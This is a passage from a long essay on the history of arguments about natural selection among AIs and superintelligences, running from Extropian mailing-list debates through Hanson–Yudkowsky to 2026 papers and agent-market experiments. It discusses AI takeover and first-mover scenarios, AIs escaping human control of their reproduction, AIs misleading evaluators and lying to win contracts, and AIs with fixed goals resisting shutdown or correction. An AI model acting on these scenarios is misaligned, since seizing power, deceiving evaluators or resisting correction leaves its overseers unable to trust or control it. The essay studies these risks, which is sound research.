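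A mind that can copy itself already contains all the machinery a rogue program needs to spread, so a small error in the code that limits copying could be enough to produce one. Cancers start in roughly this way. In Tierra, a simulation by the ecologist Thomas Ray that Yudkowsky mentioned in his reply, self-copying programs soon gave rise to parasites about half their length, which multiplied by running their neighbours' copying code.

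Copies can check one another, however, with little computation. A checksum is a short number computed from a file, which changes if the file does. A 256-bit checksum will miss a random error about once in 10^77 cases. A civilisation could therefore make far more copies than it has atoms to store and expect no undetected faults, which means Yudkowsky was right about accidental errors.

Leitl's worry about shared weaknesses is harder to dismiss, because a check that every copy uses has the same gap everywhere. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours. Engineers could repair them because plenty of people and machines did not depend on the update. An attacker looking for such a gap would find it much sooner than it would turn up by chance. Yudkowsky claimed only that internal defence would be easy "in the absence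 of deliberate attack". He did not expect such an attack because he thought goals would converge, so his defence against rogue parts depended on his view of morality.

Leitl pointed out that humans are intelligent but still do not control bacteria, flies or ants. Yudkowsky answered that he had far too little processing power to simulate the Earth's evolution. That is a fair answer, but it means that a superintelligence can control the programs inside it only while it has a large advantage over all of them together.

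### Giving up objective values

By his own account, Yudkowsky abandoned the belief in convergence in about 2003. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) he wrote that he was no longer sure of the year, but he placed the change after a book chapter he had written in 2002. He also complained that he had overlooked something obvious for six years, counting from an AI design of 1997. One reader remembered the change as coming about a year earlier. In 2001 Yudkowsky was already recommending that programmers make an AI friendly as a precaution, although he was unsure whether a superintelligence could turn everything within reach into paperclips.

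He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection when he tried to write a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without thinking or evolving. This gave him a third example, and he saw that all three narrow the future to a small part of what is possible. He called anything that does this an optimization process. A mind of this kind needs a model of its actions' consequences and a utility function that scores each outcome. Given a suitable utility function, it would steer the future anywhere. Looking back at his 1997 design, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose and filled space with generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

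If superintelligences can have any goal, they can disagree and fight, so any defence must account for deliberate attack. This new view undermined most of what Yudkowsky had told Leitl. He still held that natural selection would not shape the future, and by January 2004 he was defending that conclusion with population genetics.

### Metzger and the conditions for selection

The argument took place on SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky had founded. Perry Metzger thought that getting rid of selection would be like getting rid of gravitation. Wherever resources are limited and several competitors can pass on their characteristics, he wrote, there is selection pressure. Yudkowsky answered that this was not enough, and that a noticeable amount of selection needs all of the following:

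1. Resources are limited.
2. Individuals die often, which frees resources.
3. Competing individuals have characteristics that they pass on.
4. Those characteristics vary substantially.
5. Reproductive success varies substantially.
6. The characteristics correlate with success.
7. All of this continues for many generations.

Lewontin's three conditions determine whether selection happens. Yudkowsky's longer list is about how much selection happens, which matters more for predicting what machines will be like. Metzger disputed everything on the list except the limit on resources.

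Metzger disputed that evolution needs frequent death, pointing out that many single-celled organisms have no fixed lifespan and still evolve. But such cells die in enormous numbers from hunger, viruses and predators. His example shows that evolution can happen without ageing, and Yudkowsky had not claimed otherwise. Metzger's better answer was that death would stay common because well-prepared entities would keep meeting badly prepared ones.

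Selection can work without deaths while a population is growing, as it did with the two bakery chains, but growth has to end. If nothing dies, a tonne of machinery can double about 166 times before it uses as much matter as the visible universe contains. In that time, a variant that starts as one in a million and grows 1 per cent faster than the rest only triples its share. It would have to grow about 12 per cent faster to reach half of the total before matter ran out. Once matter ran out, the shares would never change. Yudkowsky was therefore right that small advantages hardly matter without death, but large ones do, and so does a head start.

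Metzger replied that any variation creates distinct classes of competitor, and that a little is enough to begin with. Even entities that start out identical will have different experiences, some of which will be useful. This is his strongest point because, as Bostrom also argued, a mind that learns will change even if copying is perfect.

Yudkowsky also held that selection uses up the variation it depends on. Metzger replied that he could see billions of species. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, by the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026), sets out the standard result behind Yudkowsky's remark. Without mutation, average success rises each generation by the variance in success divided by the average. If half a population leaves one offspring each and the other half leaves three, the average is 2. Over the next three generations it rises to 2.5, 2.8 and 2.93, in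 ever smaller steps as the less successful type disappears. The Earth has kept its many species because copying errors keep supplying new variants. Superintelligent machines might not allow a comparable supply.

Metzger thought that the correlation between characteristics and success, though crucial for animals with DNA, would matter less for machines that design their descendants. He was wrong, and his point helps his opponent, because selection does not act on a trait that has no connection with success. If each generation designs the next from scratch, a successful mind's descendants may not resemble it, and then its success does not spread its traits.

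Harris modeled this situation with AIs that design their own successors, while people decide how much computing power each line receives. Success need not increase over time, and could fall to zero if each program designed a slightly worse one. But it climbs to the highest reachable level if success has an upper limit and every AI has at least a small fixed chance of founding a line of descendants just like itself.

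Yudkowsky's later picture of a superintelligence comes close to meeting Harris's condition, because such a mind would try to pass on its goals unchanged, as Moravec's companies might with their built-in laws. This would produce fewer new variants but make every existing difference between minds almost perfectly heritable. A single such mind would keep its goals, but a hundred with different goals would be a better population for selection to act on than any group of animals.

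### How many generations?

Metzger argued that even a slight advantage adds up, like compound interest. This is how a constitution with a 1 per cent advantage per century would spread from one Ex in a million to half of them. Each century would multiply the ratio of holders to non-holders by 1.01, so the spread would take ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.01) centuries, or about 1,390. The same calculation works for generations of any length and for other advantages:

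| Advantage per generation | Generations from one in a million to half | At 25 years a generation | At one copy a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 13,800 | 345,000 years | 38 years |
| 1 per cent | 1,390 | 35,000 years | under 4 years |
| 10 per cent | 145 | 3,600 years | 5 months |
| 100 per cent | 20 | 500 years | 20 days |

Metzger's compound interest therefore builds up very slowly among human beings and quickly among programs. The table also assumes that the trait is already established. A single new individual with a 1 per cent advantage has about one chance in fifty of founding a lasting line, because most small families die out through bad luck.

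Yudkowsky's best reply to the last column was that intelligence optimizes far faster than selection. A 1 per cent advantage takes four years to spread, and in that time a superintelligence could redesign itself many times and make the trait obsolete. But it would have less time against a variant that doubled its numbers relative to the rest every day, since that variant would dominate in three weeks.

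As an example of rapid change, Metzger cited Russian work on domesticating wild animals, which he said had produced astounding changes within six to twelve generations. The best-known case is the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev's experiment on silver foxes, which began in 1959. By the sixth generation, some of the foxes were seeking out people and whimpering for attention. Belyaev achieved this so quickly by allowing only about one male in twenty and one female in five to breed. The experiment shows that "many generations" are unnecessary when selection is that severe. It also produced affectionate animals, which is not the result Metzger expected from competition among superintelligences.

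Selection can build complicated traits such as eyes from many small improvements, which takes thousands of generations of accurate copying. It can also pick winners from designs that already exist. The argument between Moravec and Yudkowsky went astray partly because they had different kinds of selection in mind. Yudkowsky was right that design would build complicated traits better, and he developed the point in his 2007 essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. A reader of the essay replied that a single step is enough to pick a winner, if one self-copying device among many happens to have a broken off-switch. Moravec's evolving constitutions need only this second kind of selection, since his Exes do their own engineering.

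Once Yudkowsky had given up convergence, his conclusion depended on there being few superintelligences for selection to act on. Accurate copying and rapid redesign stop new rivals from arising by accident, but they don't remove rivals that other people have built. A guardian superintelligence like the one he called the Sysop would have kept the number small by preventing such rivals. Without one, his list of conditions shows only that selection among superintelligences would be imperceptibly slow if the differences between them were small.

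### Wild animals or livestock?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, revived the selection argument in 2023 without assuming that machines would control their own copying. Companies and armies copy and adapt the AIs that do well and drop the others, and he thought this already satisfied Lewontin's conditions. He expected many kinds of AI, because different users want different things.

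In one of Hendrycks's examples, some firms tell their AIs not to break the law, and others tell them not to get caught breaking it. The second kind of AI has all the options of the first and a few more, so it will tend to win. He expected competition to produce, over time, AIs that deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off, whether or not anybody wanted them.

The example works only if breaking the law is profitable. Suppose that it adds 10 to the profit on a job and the authorities catch one offence in twenty. Any fine above 200 then makes the law-breaking AI less profitable on average, and competition favours the law-abiding one. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends on how well courts, customers and regulators can see what AIs do, and he expected human supervision to weaken as AIs took over more decisions.

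In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accepted that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but denied that it must therefore produce selfish machines. Dogs also meet the conditions, yet most breeds became docile because breeders chose which dogs had puppies and got rid of those that attacked people. On this view, an AI is domesticated as long as people control its reproduction. If it starts copying itself without permission, it has "gone feral", and Boudry and Friederich agreed with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs competing in that state could be a grave danger.

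They also doubted that AI lineages would stay distinct enough for selection to work as it does on animals, because companies borrow one another's methods and sometimes replace a whole design at once. They did not think that competition always makes technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer because passengers want safe flights.

The comparison with dogs answers one important step in Hendrycks's argument, since Belyaev's foxes became friendlier under intense selection. But Boudry and Friederich conceded that "domesticated" does not mean safe. An army could breed AIs to kill efficiently while fully controlling their numbers. Breeders can also select only for what they notice. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Everyone can see a plane crash, but people may not notice bad advice from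 a machine that knows more than they do.

Boudry and Friederich considered whether an AI might hide selfish aims from the people selecting it. They replied that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain, and that the trait would have to grow over many generations without the designers reacting. Harris's model makes the first objection less convincing. In it, an AI that makes a better impression on its evaluators receives more computing power, whether or not the impression is accurate. If misleading evaluators adds to the success an AI gets from real ability, selection increases both the ability and the tendency to mislead. The AI needs no selfish motive and need not know that anybody is judging it. Harris suggested allotting computing power by objective tests instead of human opinion. That would help with theorem-proving or chip design, but much of what people want from an AI,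 such as honest advice, has no such test.

### What happens if control is imperfect

The dispute reached the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, by the biologists and AI researchers Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. They distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They thought AI safety debates had underrated both. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be centralised, absolute and complete.

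According to TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* (2026), they answer the comparison with livestock by arguing that imperfect control selects for AIs that escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The mechanism is sound, but control does not have to be perfect to stop rogue AIs from spreading. Suppose each rogue copy tries to copy itself 50 times and the authorities stop 99 per cent of the attempts. Each copy then leaves half a successor on average, and the line soon dies out after about two copies in all. If a variant gets through 3 per cent of the time, it leaves 1.5 successors on average, and after twenty rounds it has more than 3,000 descendants. Control therefore has to keep every variant below an average of one successor. That gets harder as escapes become more frequent, because each escape is another chance for a variant that is better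 at escaping to appear.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replied that the breeder scenarios are what he and Friederich had called domestication. Müller and his colleagues' examples of these scenarios include the methods AI developers already use to vary prompts and models and keep the best, but Boudry pointed out that people choose the tests at every stage. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) likewise concluded that Darwinian evolution deserved more attention in discussions of AI risk, but that feral AI was further away than the three researchers had suggested. Neither side disputes that AIs competing freely for resources would be dangerous.

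### Experiments on selection among AI agents

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested what happens when breeders choose badly. They gave twenty copies of one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The copies differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before it starts work. Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market a wrong answer cost 500, while in the other errors carried no penalty but the agent paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) it wrote.

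Agents that ran out of money left the market. The researchers replaced each one with a new agent, whose prompt the model wrote by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. No agent knew the rules, learned its results or remembered earlier rounds, so none could plan to exploit the market.

Over ten runs, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in the market that punished errors. In the market that charged for tokens, it fell from 37 to 10 per cent, while average output fell from 309 tokens to 160. One prompt in that market began "You are a silent calculator". In a control, the researchers paid no agents and replaced two at random each round. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, which could be chance but may mean that rewriting tends to add detail to a prompt. This was still far from the final accuracy in either market, so selection explains most of the difference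 in accuracy.

So few generations were enough because the payment rules made selection severe, as it was for the foxes. An agent in the first market had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. In the second it could afford 100 tokens a question, so a typical early agent lost about 209 units a round and was bankrupt by the fifth. Over a whole run, the first market replaced about nineteen agents in a population of twenty, and the second replaced about fifty.

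Nobody wanted calculators that were wrong nine times out of ten. The model does arithmetic better when it writes out the steps, so a market that made writing expensive also made accurate calculators rare. Biologists call such traits correlated, and a breeder who selects for one gets the other too. The experiment falls between the two sides' positions. People controlled every act of reproduction, as Boudry and Friederich require, and still got something harmful that they had not selected for. But the result depended on a market in which no customer checked the answers, and Pilgrim and colleagues agreed that such agents would be less likely to succeed where somebody checks.

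In an earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, AI agents could give resources to one another, and the more successful half of each generation survived to advise the next. Over ten generations, agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative and those built on GPT-4o became less so. The same kind of selection can therefore have opposite results, depending on the model it starts from. But the experiment had no control without selection, so changes in how agents passed on advice might account for some of these results.

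Another experiment from 2026 sounds more alarming but has less to do with selection. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents bid against each other for contracts by describing their own abilities, which the client could not see. After a session, each agent reflected on it and rewrote its strategy. When the researchers permitted deception, the model Qwen raised its win rate from 12 to 56 per cent and lied more often. But this was one agent revising its methods once, with no population or offspring, so it cannot establish the paper's claim that deception is evolutionarily stable. Competition did not create the lying either, since every model had made a false claim in at least 84 per cent of its single-round bids before any revision. The experiment does show that practice makes lies more effective against a client who cannot check them.

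### Would a superintelligence let itself be selected?

All of these agents were much less capable than the machines that Leitl and Yudkowsky argued about. Boudry and Friederich considered such machines at the end of their paper and reached a conclusion close to Yudkowsky's in 1998. They asked why AIs far more intelligent than people would submit to a blind and bumbling process when they could plan their own evolution. They saw a trend away from natural selection. People and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of total mammal mass, and neither group now lives mainly under the cycle of high birth rates and mass starvation that natural selection depends on.

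The trend is real, but in that example one species manages the others and does not compete with them. Several superintelligences would have no such manager. Each could plan its own development well and still be outgrown by another, just as dairy farmers who plan their herds carefully still go out of business when a neighbour produces milk more cheaply.

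## What did the Singularity Institute keep, and what did it drop?

The Singularity Institute planned for a future in which a superintelligence would have no rival that could outgrow it. Yudkowsky expected the first superintelligence to get so far ahead of everyone else that its goals alone would decide what happened next. He worked out most of this idea between 1998 and 2001, in arguments with other Extropians. Unlike Moravec, he meant to build what he described. In *The Plan to Singularity*, which he wrote before the institute existed, he said he intended to spend his life making it real.

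### A program that rewrites itself

The framing began with seed AI, the self-improving program that became the institute's chief subject. *Coding a Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998) gave instructions for building one. Max More was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would jump from there to vast superintelligence. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) answered him by relating a program's intelligence to its computing power and its efficiency, meaning how much intelligence it gets from that power. A more intelligent program can write more efficient code for itself, which makes it more intelligent again.

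Whether this continues depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before. If, for example, each gain makes possible another 0.9 times as large, the gains fade away and total ten times the first gain. If each makes possible another 1.1 times as large, the gains keep growing, and the first fifty total more than 1,100 times the first gain. Yudkowsky called the point where the process starts to sustain itself the "Transcend Point". He guessed that a program would reach it when it understood its own architecture. Until then it might be stuck for years, and afterwards it would quickly surpass human ability.

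He admitted that More could be right, because people are all roughly equally intelligent, which might mean that every mind gets stuck at about that level. But he replied that people don't wire their own brains. Evolution wired them, so a limit on what evolution could manage is weak evidence of a limit on a program that redesigns itself.

Hanson objected more broadly in September 1998 that people make the easy improvements first, that whole economies improve together, and that most progress comes from many small steps. If that also holds for programs, the ratio in the example might start at 1.1 and soon fall below 1. Yudkowsky replied that nothing in nature had ever improved itself in this way, so analogies with economies were no guide. That may be true, but the ratio is still unknown. Yudkowsky's best example of a self-improving program, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, had got stuck because it could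 not write programs for new subjects.

By March 1999 Yudkowsky assumed there would be a "seed Power" ("Power" was the list's word for a superintelligence) and was asking whether it should be a human or an AI. That August, Leitl told a newcomer that humanity would have to go through great turmoil. Yudkowsky disagreed, writing that "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic", given a worldwide computer network, some seed AI code and a nanotechnology laboratory connected to the internet.

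Yudkowsky meant this as good news. In the same month he wrote that a "bad" AI should be fairly hard to design, because a program with badly made motives would never become superintelligent. He still believed that very intelligent minds would discover the same values, and speed was welcome if the result was bound to be good. When he gave up that belief, he still expected the same speed, so he came to see his forecast as a warning.

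A list member who signed himself D. den Otter would rather have faced a thousand equals than one vastly superior mind. He wanted several people to upload and upgrade themselves at about the same time, and he thought the threat of mutual destruction would keep the peace among them, as it had among nuclear powers. He proposed an "Assembly of Independent Powers" as insurance against a programming mistake in any one of them.

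In March 2000 Yudkowsky replied that uploads who began as equals would not stay equal. He argued that each upgrade would make the next one easier, so the first upload to rewrite its own source code would see that it had to take control before anyone else could, and would become "the One Power". When den Otter said that such a mind would still face competition, Yudkowsky answered, "Evolution requires population." He put the chance of building a reliable guardian at between 10 and 70 per cent, and the chance of any one person coming out on top among the uploads at one in a thousand or less. The second figure assumes that only one upload survives. Den Otter disputed this because he thought that minds clever enough to destroy one another would also be clever enough to make a deal.

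### What the Sysop would do

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out the institute's plan for a "Friendly" AI, one that helps people and does not harm them. In its default scenario, a single seed AI becomes superintelligent and then develops nanotechnology as fast as physics allows, which gives it almost complete physical power over the world. If it is Friendly, it acts as a "Transition Guide", developing the dangerous technologies safely and seeing humanity through the change.

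The Transition Guide might then build a Sysop, or turn itself into one. The Sysop (short for "system operator") would be an operating system for all the matter in human space. On an ordinary computer, a program that tries to overwrite another program's memory gets an error message, because the operating system controls the memory. Similarly, if somebody in the Sysop's territory tried to turn a lump of matter into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the matter would not respond. Killing, hurting or altering people without their permission would be as impossible as breaking the conservation of momentum. People could otherwise do as they liked.

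Yudkowsky imagined the Sysop spreading its machinery over the Earth and then offering everybody alive a choice. They could stay, or they could upload and own a six-billionth of the Solar System. Each share would have a mass of about 3 × 10^20 kilograms, a third that of the dwarf planet Ceres, nearly all of it hydrogen and helium from the Sun. Anyone creating a new person might have to give that person enough computing power to live on. This rule would prevent the falling wages of Hanson's upload economy, because nobody could make a copy that had to work to stay alive.

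He gave two reasons for expecting one operating system for everybody. The first was that if each new AI ran its own territory, an aggressor would turn up sooner or later, even if most were good, and take everything not already behind strong defences. Each arrival is like drawing another card from a deck that contains the ace of spades. If one AI in a hundred is an aggressor, the chance that none has appeared drops below half after 69 arrivals and below 1 per cent after 459. The second reason was that if defences were perfect, a ruler could torture trillions of captives behind them and nobody outside could stop it. He called this a "hell polis", after the city-like communities of uploads in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*.

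Both reasons support having universal rules more than having a single ruler. The first hundred AIs could agree to inspect every newcomer, and to inspect each other for captives. Bostrom's definition would count such an agreement as a singleton if it lasted, even though it would not be one machine with one set of goals. Yudkowsky also allowed for arrangements without a single ruler. His programmers would not write the Sysop into the AI, which would choose that arrangement only if it judged the results best for people. If no single entity could safely hold so much power, a Friendly AI would set up many independent civilisations.

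He thought that people rightly fear concentrated human power because evolution gave humans a tendency to abuse it. A designed mind need not have that tendency, which would remove one danger of a single ruler. But an AI without it could still do terrible things if its designers gave it the wrong goal.

### A decisive lead and stable goals

The single-agent framing requires that one system get far ahead of everyone else and that its goals stay the same. Either condition can hold without the other.

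The size of a lead depends on the speed of growth. If two projects follow exactly the same path a week apart, and ability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.3 per cent ahead. If ability doubles every day, the leader is 128 times as capable. In 2008 Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's forecast as roughly sixty doublings within a week, which would put the leader ahead by a factor of about 10^18. A fast takeoff therefore turns an ordinary race into a world with a single decision-maker.

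Yudkowsky (2006) gave the fullest statement of this in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a book that Bostrom co-edited. He described a "first-mover effect", in which the future depends mainly on whichever mind first crosses some threshold. For this to hold, that mind must be able to wipe out humanity if it is unfriendly, and to stop hostile rivals if it is friendly. Its lead can be small. In one of his examples, an AI gets nanotechnology six hours before its rival, long enough to disable the rival's work. The chapter also contains his best-known explanation of why an indifferent machine is dangerous: "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Moravec's Exes eat their neighbours for the same reason, but Yudkowsky's AI would do so even without competitors.

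Yudkowsky's argument for stable goals came from the exchange with den Otter, who had said that a real Power could surely rewrite its own purposes. Yudkowsky agreed that it could, but asked why it would want to. A guardian whose goal is to protect people might consider becoming a mind that cares only about its own pleasure. The pleasure-seeking mind would approve of the change, but it does not exist yet, so the guardian makes the decision, and by its present goal the change would be a disaster.

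This covers deliberate changes but not mistakes. If every major redesign had one chance in a thousand of damaging the goals unnoticed, they would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand redesigns. Keeping a goal constant through self-modification was also harder than Yudkowsky (2004) suggested in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, where he called the problem "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". In 2013 he and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle that comes from Löb's theorem in mathematical logic. A cautious AI might want to prove that its successor's reasoning is sound before building it. But a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so the AI could prove this only for successors that reason in a weaker system than its own, and they in turn only for weaker ones still.

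An AI that pulled ahead without stable goals would resemble de Garis's artilect experimenting on itself, with nobody left to correct it. Selection would act readily on several AIs that had stable goals but no decisive lead. Yudkowsky took this second possibility seriously in *Creating Friendly AI*, where he wrote that a careful designer should not assume there would be only one AI. He thought it safer to prepare for many different AIs, possibly evolving, where one bad AI in millions could do severe damage.

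Stability also makes a bad goal permanent, because an AI with a fixed goal will not let anybody change it, including programmers who have noticed their error. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed giving the AI a procedure instead of a list of moral rules. The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree. If people would not want such a machine on reflection, it would replace itself with something they did want or shut itself down. The proposal still assumes that programmers can get the procedure right the first time, since a machine with a faulty idea of human wishes would use that idea to decide whether to replace itself or shut down.

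### What carried over

The table compares the older visions with the institute's texts up to 2006. "Argued" means Yudkowsky gave reasons for the change, whether or not they were good.

| Element | Older visions | The institute's version | Result | Argued or assumed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-redesign | Exes and artilects rebuild themselves | Seed AI (*Singularity Analysis*) | Kept, and now the cause of nearly everything else | Argued |
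| Expansion into space | Exes and frontier colonists spread | The Sysop runs the Solar System, then all human space (*Creating Friendly AI*) | Kept | Assumed |
| Fixed core of values | Moravec's constitutions | A goal that stays constant through self-modification (*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*) | Altered | Argued |
| Number of agents | Many | One first mover (reply to den Otter) | Many dropped | Argued |
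| Markets and wages | Machines and uploads earn their living | Equal shares of the Solar System (*Creating Friendly AI*) | Markets and wages dropped, property kept | Mostly assumed |
| Law and voters | Voters tax companies that have the law built in | Rules that work like physics, and wishes in place of votes (*Creating Friendly AI*, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*) | Altered | Argued |
| Human factions | Cosmists fight Terrans | Rival AI projects, with no special say for programmers (*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*) | Altered | Partly argued |
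| Pace | Decades | Weeks or hours (*Creating Friendly AI*) | Altered | Argued |
| Selection on values | Decides what minds are like | Absent if the plan works | Dropped from the forecast, kept as a danger | Argued |
| Approval of human replacement | Moravec and the Cosmists approve | "Defend humans" (*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*) | Dropped | Argued |

In both Moravec's constitution and Yudkowsky's constant goal, a small core stays the same while everything around it changes. Competition decides which constitutions become common among Exes, whereas a seed AI has no competitors and judges every change by the goal it started with. Moravec could therefore wait to see which values won, but Yudkowsky's programmers had to choose correctly before they started. He wrote that they must not make any unrecoverable errors.

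The Singularity Institute dropped markets with much less discussion. Many futurists assumed that an AI would have to trade with people to survive, because it would be one participant in a world economy. Yudkowsky told designers to assume that it would not. He compared this to planning a toll bridge, where accountants should expect half the forecast traffic and engineers should expect ten times as much, most of it heavy lorries. The engineers' figure is a sensible safety margin, but it does not predict traffic. Yudkowsky said he also thought a fast takeoff was the most likely outcome, but he did not work out how markets would affect AI if the takeoff were slow.

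In a discussion of roughly human-level AIs working in the ordinary economy, Yudkowsky imagined a Friendly AI at an advertising company refusing to aim cigarette advertisements at people. It tells its employer to buy a simpler AI if he wants that done. The employer presumably would. Companies that bought obedient AIs would sell more advertisements, and AIs with a conscience would lose their jobs to AIs without one. This is an instance of the selection argument, though Yudkowsky did not remark on it.

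He discussed evolution as a way of building AI, which was de Garis's method, and rejected it as inefficient and unsafe. He imagined a mind with 1,000 units of computing that needs 10 to test each change to itself. It can use the other 990 to think through a single proposal, use 90 on each of ten proposals, or test a hundred blind changes. Blind trial, he argued, makes sense only while the mind is too stupid for thinking to help much. It is dangerous because selection preserves only the traits it tests. An AI bred to win at chess will lose every feature, including kindness, that does not help it win.

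He also considered equal Friendly AIs that buy their own computers and reproduce in an economy. He expected them to inspect one another for corrupted goals and to "smash evolution flat". This is plausible for a population that starts out Friendly and wants to stay that way, but it doesn't help with a mixed population in which some members don't want their goals corrected.

De Garis wanted a worldwide debate before anyone built an artilect, and the institute took nearly the opposite line. If a project found a takeoff under way, Yudkowsky wanted it to telephone the institute's specialist, who was to tell no one else, not even Yudkowsky, because publicity might set off a global panic. By 2004 he had a better answer to who should decide. The programmers were "ordinary shmucks" with no right to a larger vote than anybody else. But a Terran would hardly feel consulted by a machine that had calculated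 what he would think if he were wiser. Nor would this exactly be a vote, since a strong and settled wish among 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a confused one among 60 per cent.

The last idea Yudkowsky dropped was his approval of human replacement. In the March 2000 exchange he still wrote that if the universe had an objective purpose, it would take precedence over his altruism towards people. Once he no longer expected to find such a purpose, he had no reason to accept humanity's replacement. He kept the hope that people would become something greater, provided each chose it.

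### Hanson's future and Yudkowsky's fear of it

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the matter on a shared blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. They used "foom" to mean a fast takeoff confined to one place.

Hanson's test case was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who planned in the 1960s for a team to build computer tools, use them to build better tools, and repeat. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools only weakly improved their makers' abilities, whereas a seed AI would improve its own ability to make improvements.

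The argument turned to values in the post *Total Tech Wars*. Hanson warned that people can make any big technology into a war by expecting others to treat it as one. Yudkowsky answered that this is true only in some cases, and distinguished three:

- If progress is smooth, nobody dominates even when competitors keep their discoveries secret.
- If it is somewhat steep, a secretive competitor can pull ahead, but sharing keeps everybody close together. Here expectations matter, because fear of secrecy produces secrecy.
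- If it contains cliffs, the next discovery gives somebody the option of taking over whatever was shared before.

He put nanotechnology in the middle case and AI in the last.

In *Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky called a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent". He argued that rival powers would spend enormous resources on defence. Without a central system of property rights, they would race to burn the cosmic commons, and most minds would end up as "rapacious hardscrapple frontier replicators". He took both phrases from Hanson's papers. He also feared that a sadist in some obscure star system would own a septillion captive minds. He wrote that any satisfactory future needs at least some stable rules that hold everywhere.

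The institute kept the selection argument as a reason to want a singleton. Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff to produce a single mind, so competition would not shape minds afterward. But he accepted Hanson's account of what would happen if there were many minds, and it was a large part of why he wanted a singleton. He wanted one even without a fast takeoff. He said that if he came to believe a fast takeoff was impossible, he would try to get uploads to set up a shared operating system with a constitution, perhaps under majority control, to prevent the race for the stars.

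Hanson described the same future calmly in *Two Visions Of Heritage*. He wrote that people today had inherited their bodies, minds and habits from a long series of mostly competitive processes, and that values had changed and would go on changing. People of today might live on as "ancients" at the margins of a far richer world. Future beings would not let them keep most of that world's income, but would probably respect limited claims, such as to land or sunlight, to keep the peace among themselves. If the economy grew a trillionfold, even a billionth of it would give the ancients a thousand times today's output.

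Hanson contrasted this with what he saw as Yudkowsky's story, in which a few geniuses build a god and teach it what to love. Yudkowsky said the summary was not even a poor representation of his views, and asked what Hanson valued that would still exist when almost nobody valued it. If the answer was nothing, Yudkowsky argued, Hanson had described a universe empty of value. Hanson said he was describing the universe as it is, not as he would like it to be. As an example of a change in values, he described uploads who are only mildly upset at dying because recent copies of them survive, which did not seem terrible to him.

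The example is an easy one, since many people could learn to live with it. Hanson's frontier colonists, who spend nearly everything on seeds, are a much harder case for his side. Yudkowsky's question also had a weakness, because it treated values as either present or absent and left little room for descendants who keep some of what people care about, lose some and add things of their own.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether humans would keep their property. Hanson thought economists understood well how selfish beings cooperate. He expected theft from humans to worry everyone else who owned something, and had once used the same reasoning to explain why short people don't rob tall ones. Yudkowsky feared that AIs able to read each other's code could easily agree to exclude humans, and only humans, from their legal system. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, argued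 that humans could stay rich in Hanson's world only if the uploads were obedient, and that a government with obedient uploads could use them to take over the world. The best answer to both objections is Hanson's earlier hope that uploads would have human friends. That protection would weaken as the copies changed, and it would be weaker still for AIs that had never been human.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were closer on the plan than the tone suggests. Hanson said he found it hard to believe that an AI's growth could outrun the rest of the world so completely. But he accepted that building a friendly one first was the only reasonable strategy if it could and nobody could prevent other attempts. Asked about a magic ring that makes its owner all-powerful, he said he would take it if he thought somebody worse was about to. He approved of Yudkowsky's working on such plans, but objected that too many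 people might overestimate the scenario and neglect others. He also thought that announcing an intention to take over the world, even kindly, sounded like a declaration of total war, and de Garis's Terrans would have agreed.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about how fast one project could get ahead of the others, and next about how much to mind if values drift. They also had different expectations of how AI would be built. Hanson found it plausible that AI needed a huge store of knowledge entered by hand, as in Lenat's Cyc project, while Yudkowsky hoped for deep mathematical insight. The leading systems of 2026 fit neither expectation. They learned from human writing, part of the heritage that Hanson emphasised, but they absorbed it in months. Several companies have reached similar ability at similar times, which is closer to Hanson's picture, but this does not show that the race will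 stay close once AI does most of the research.

### The framing since 2008

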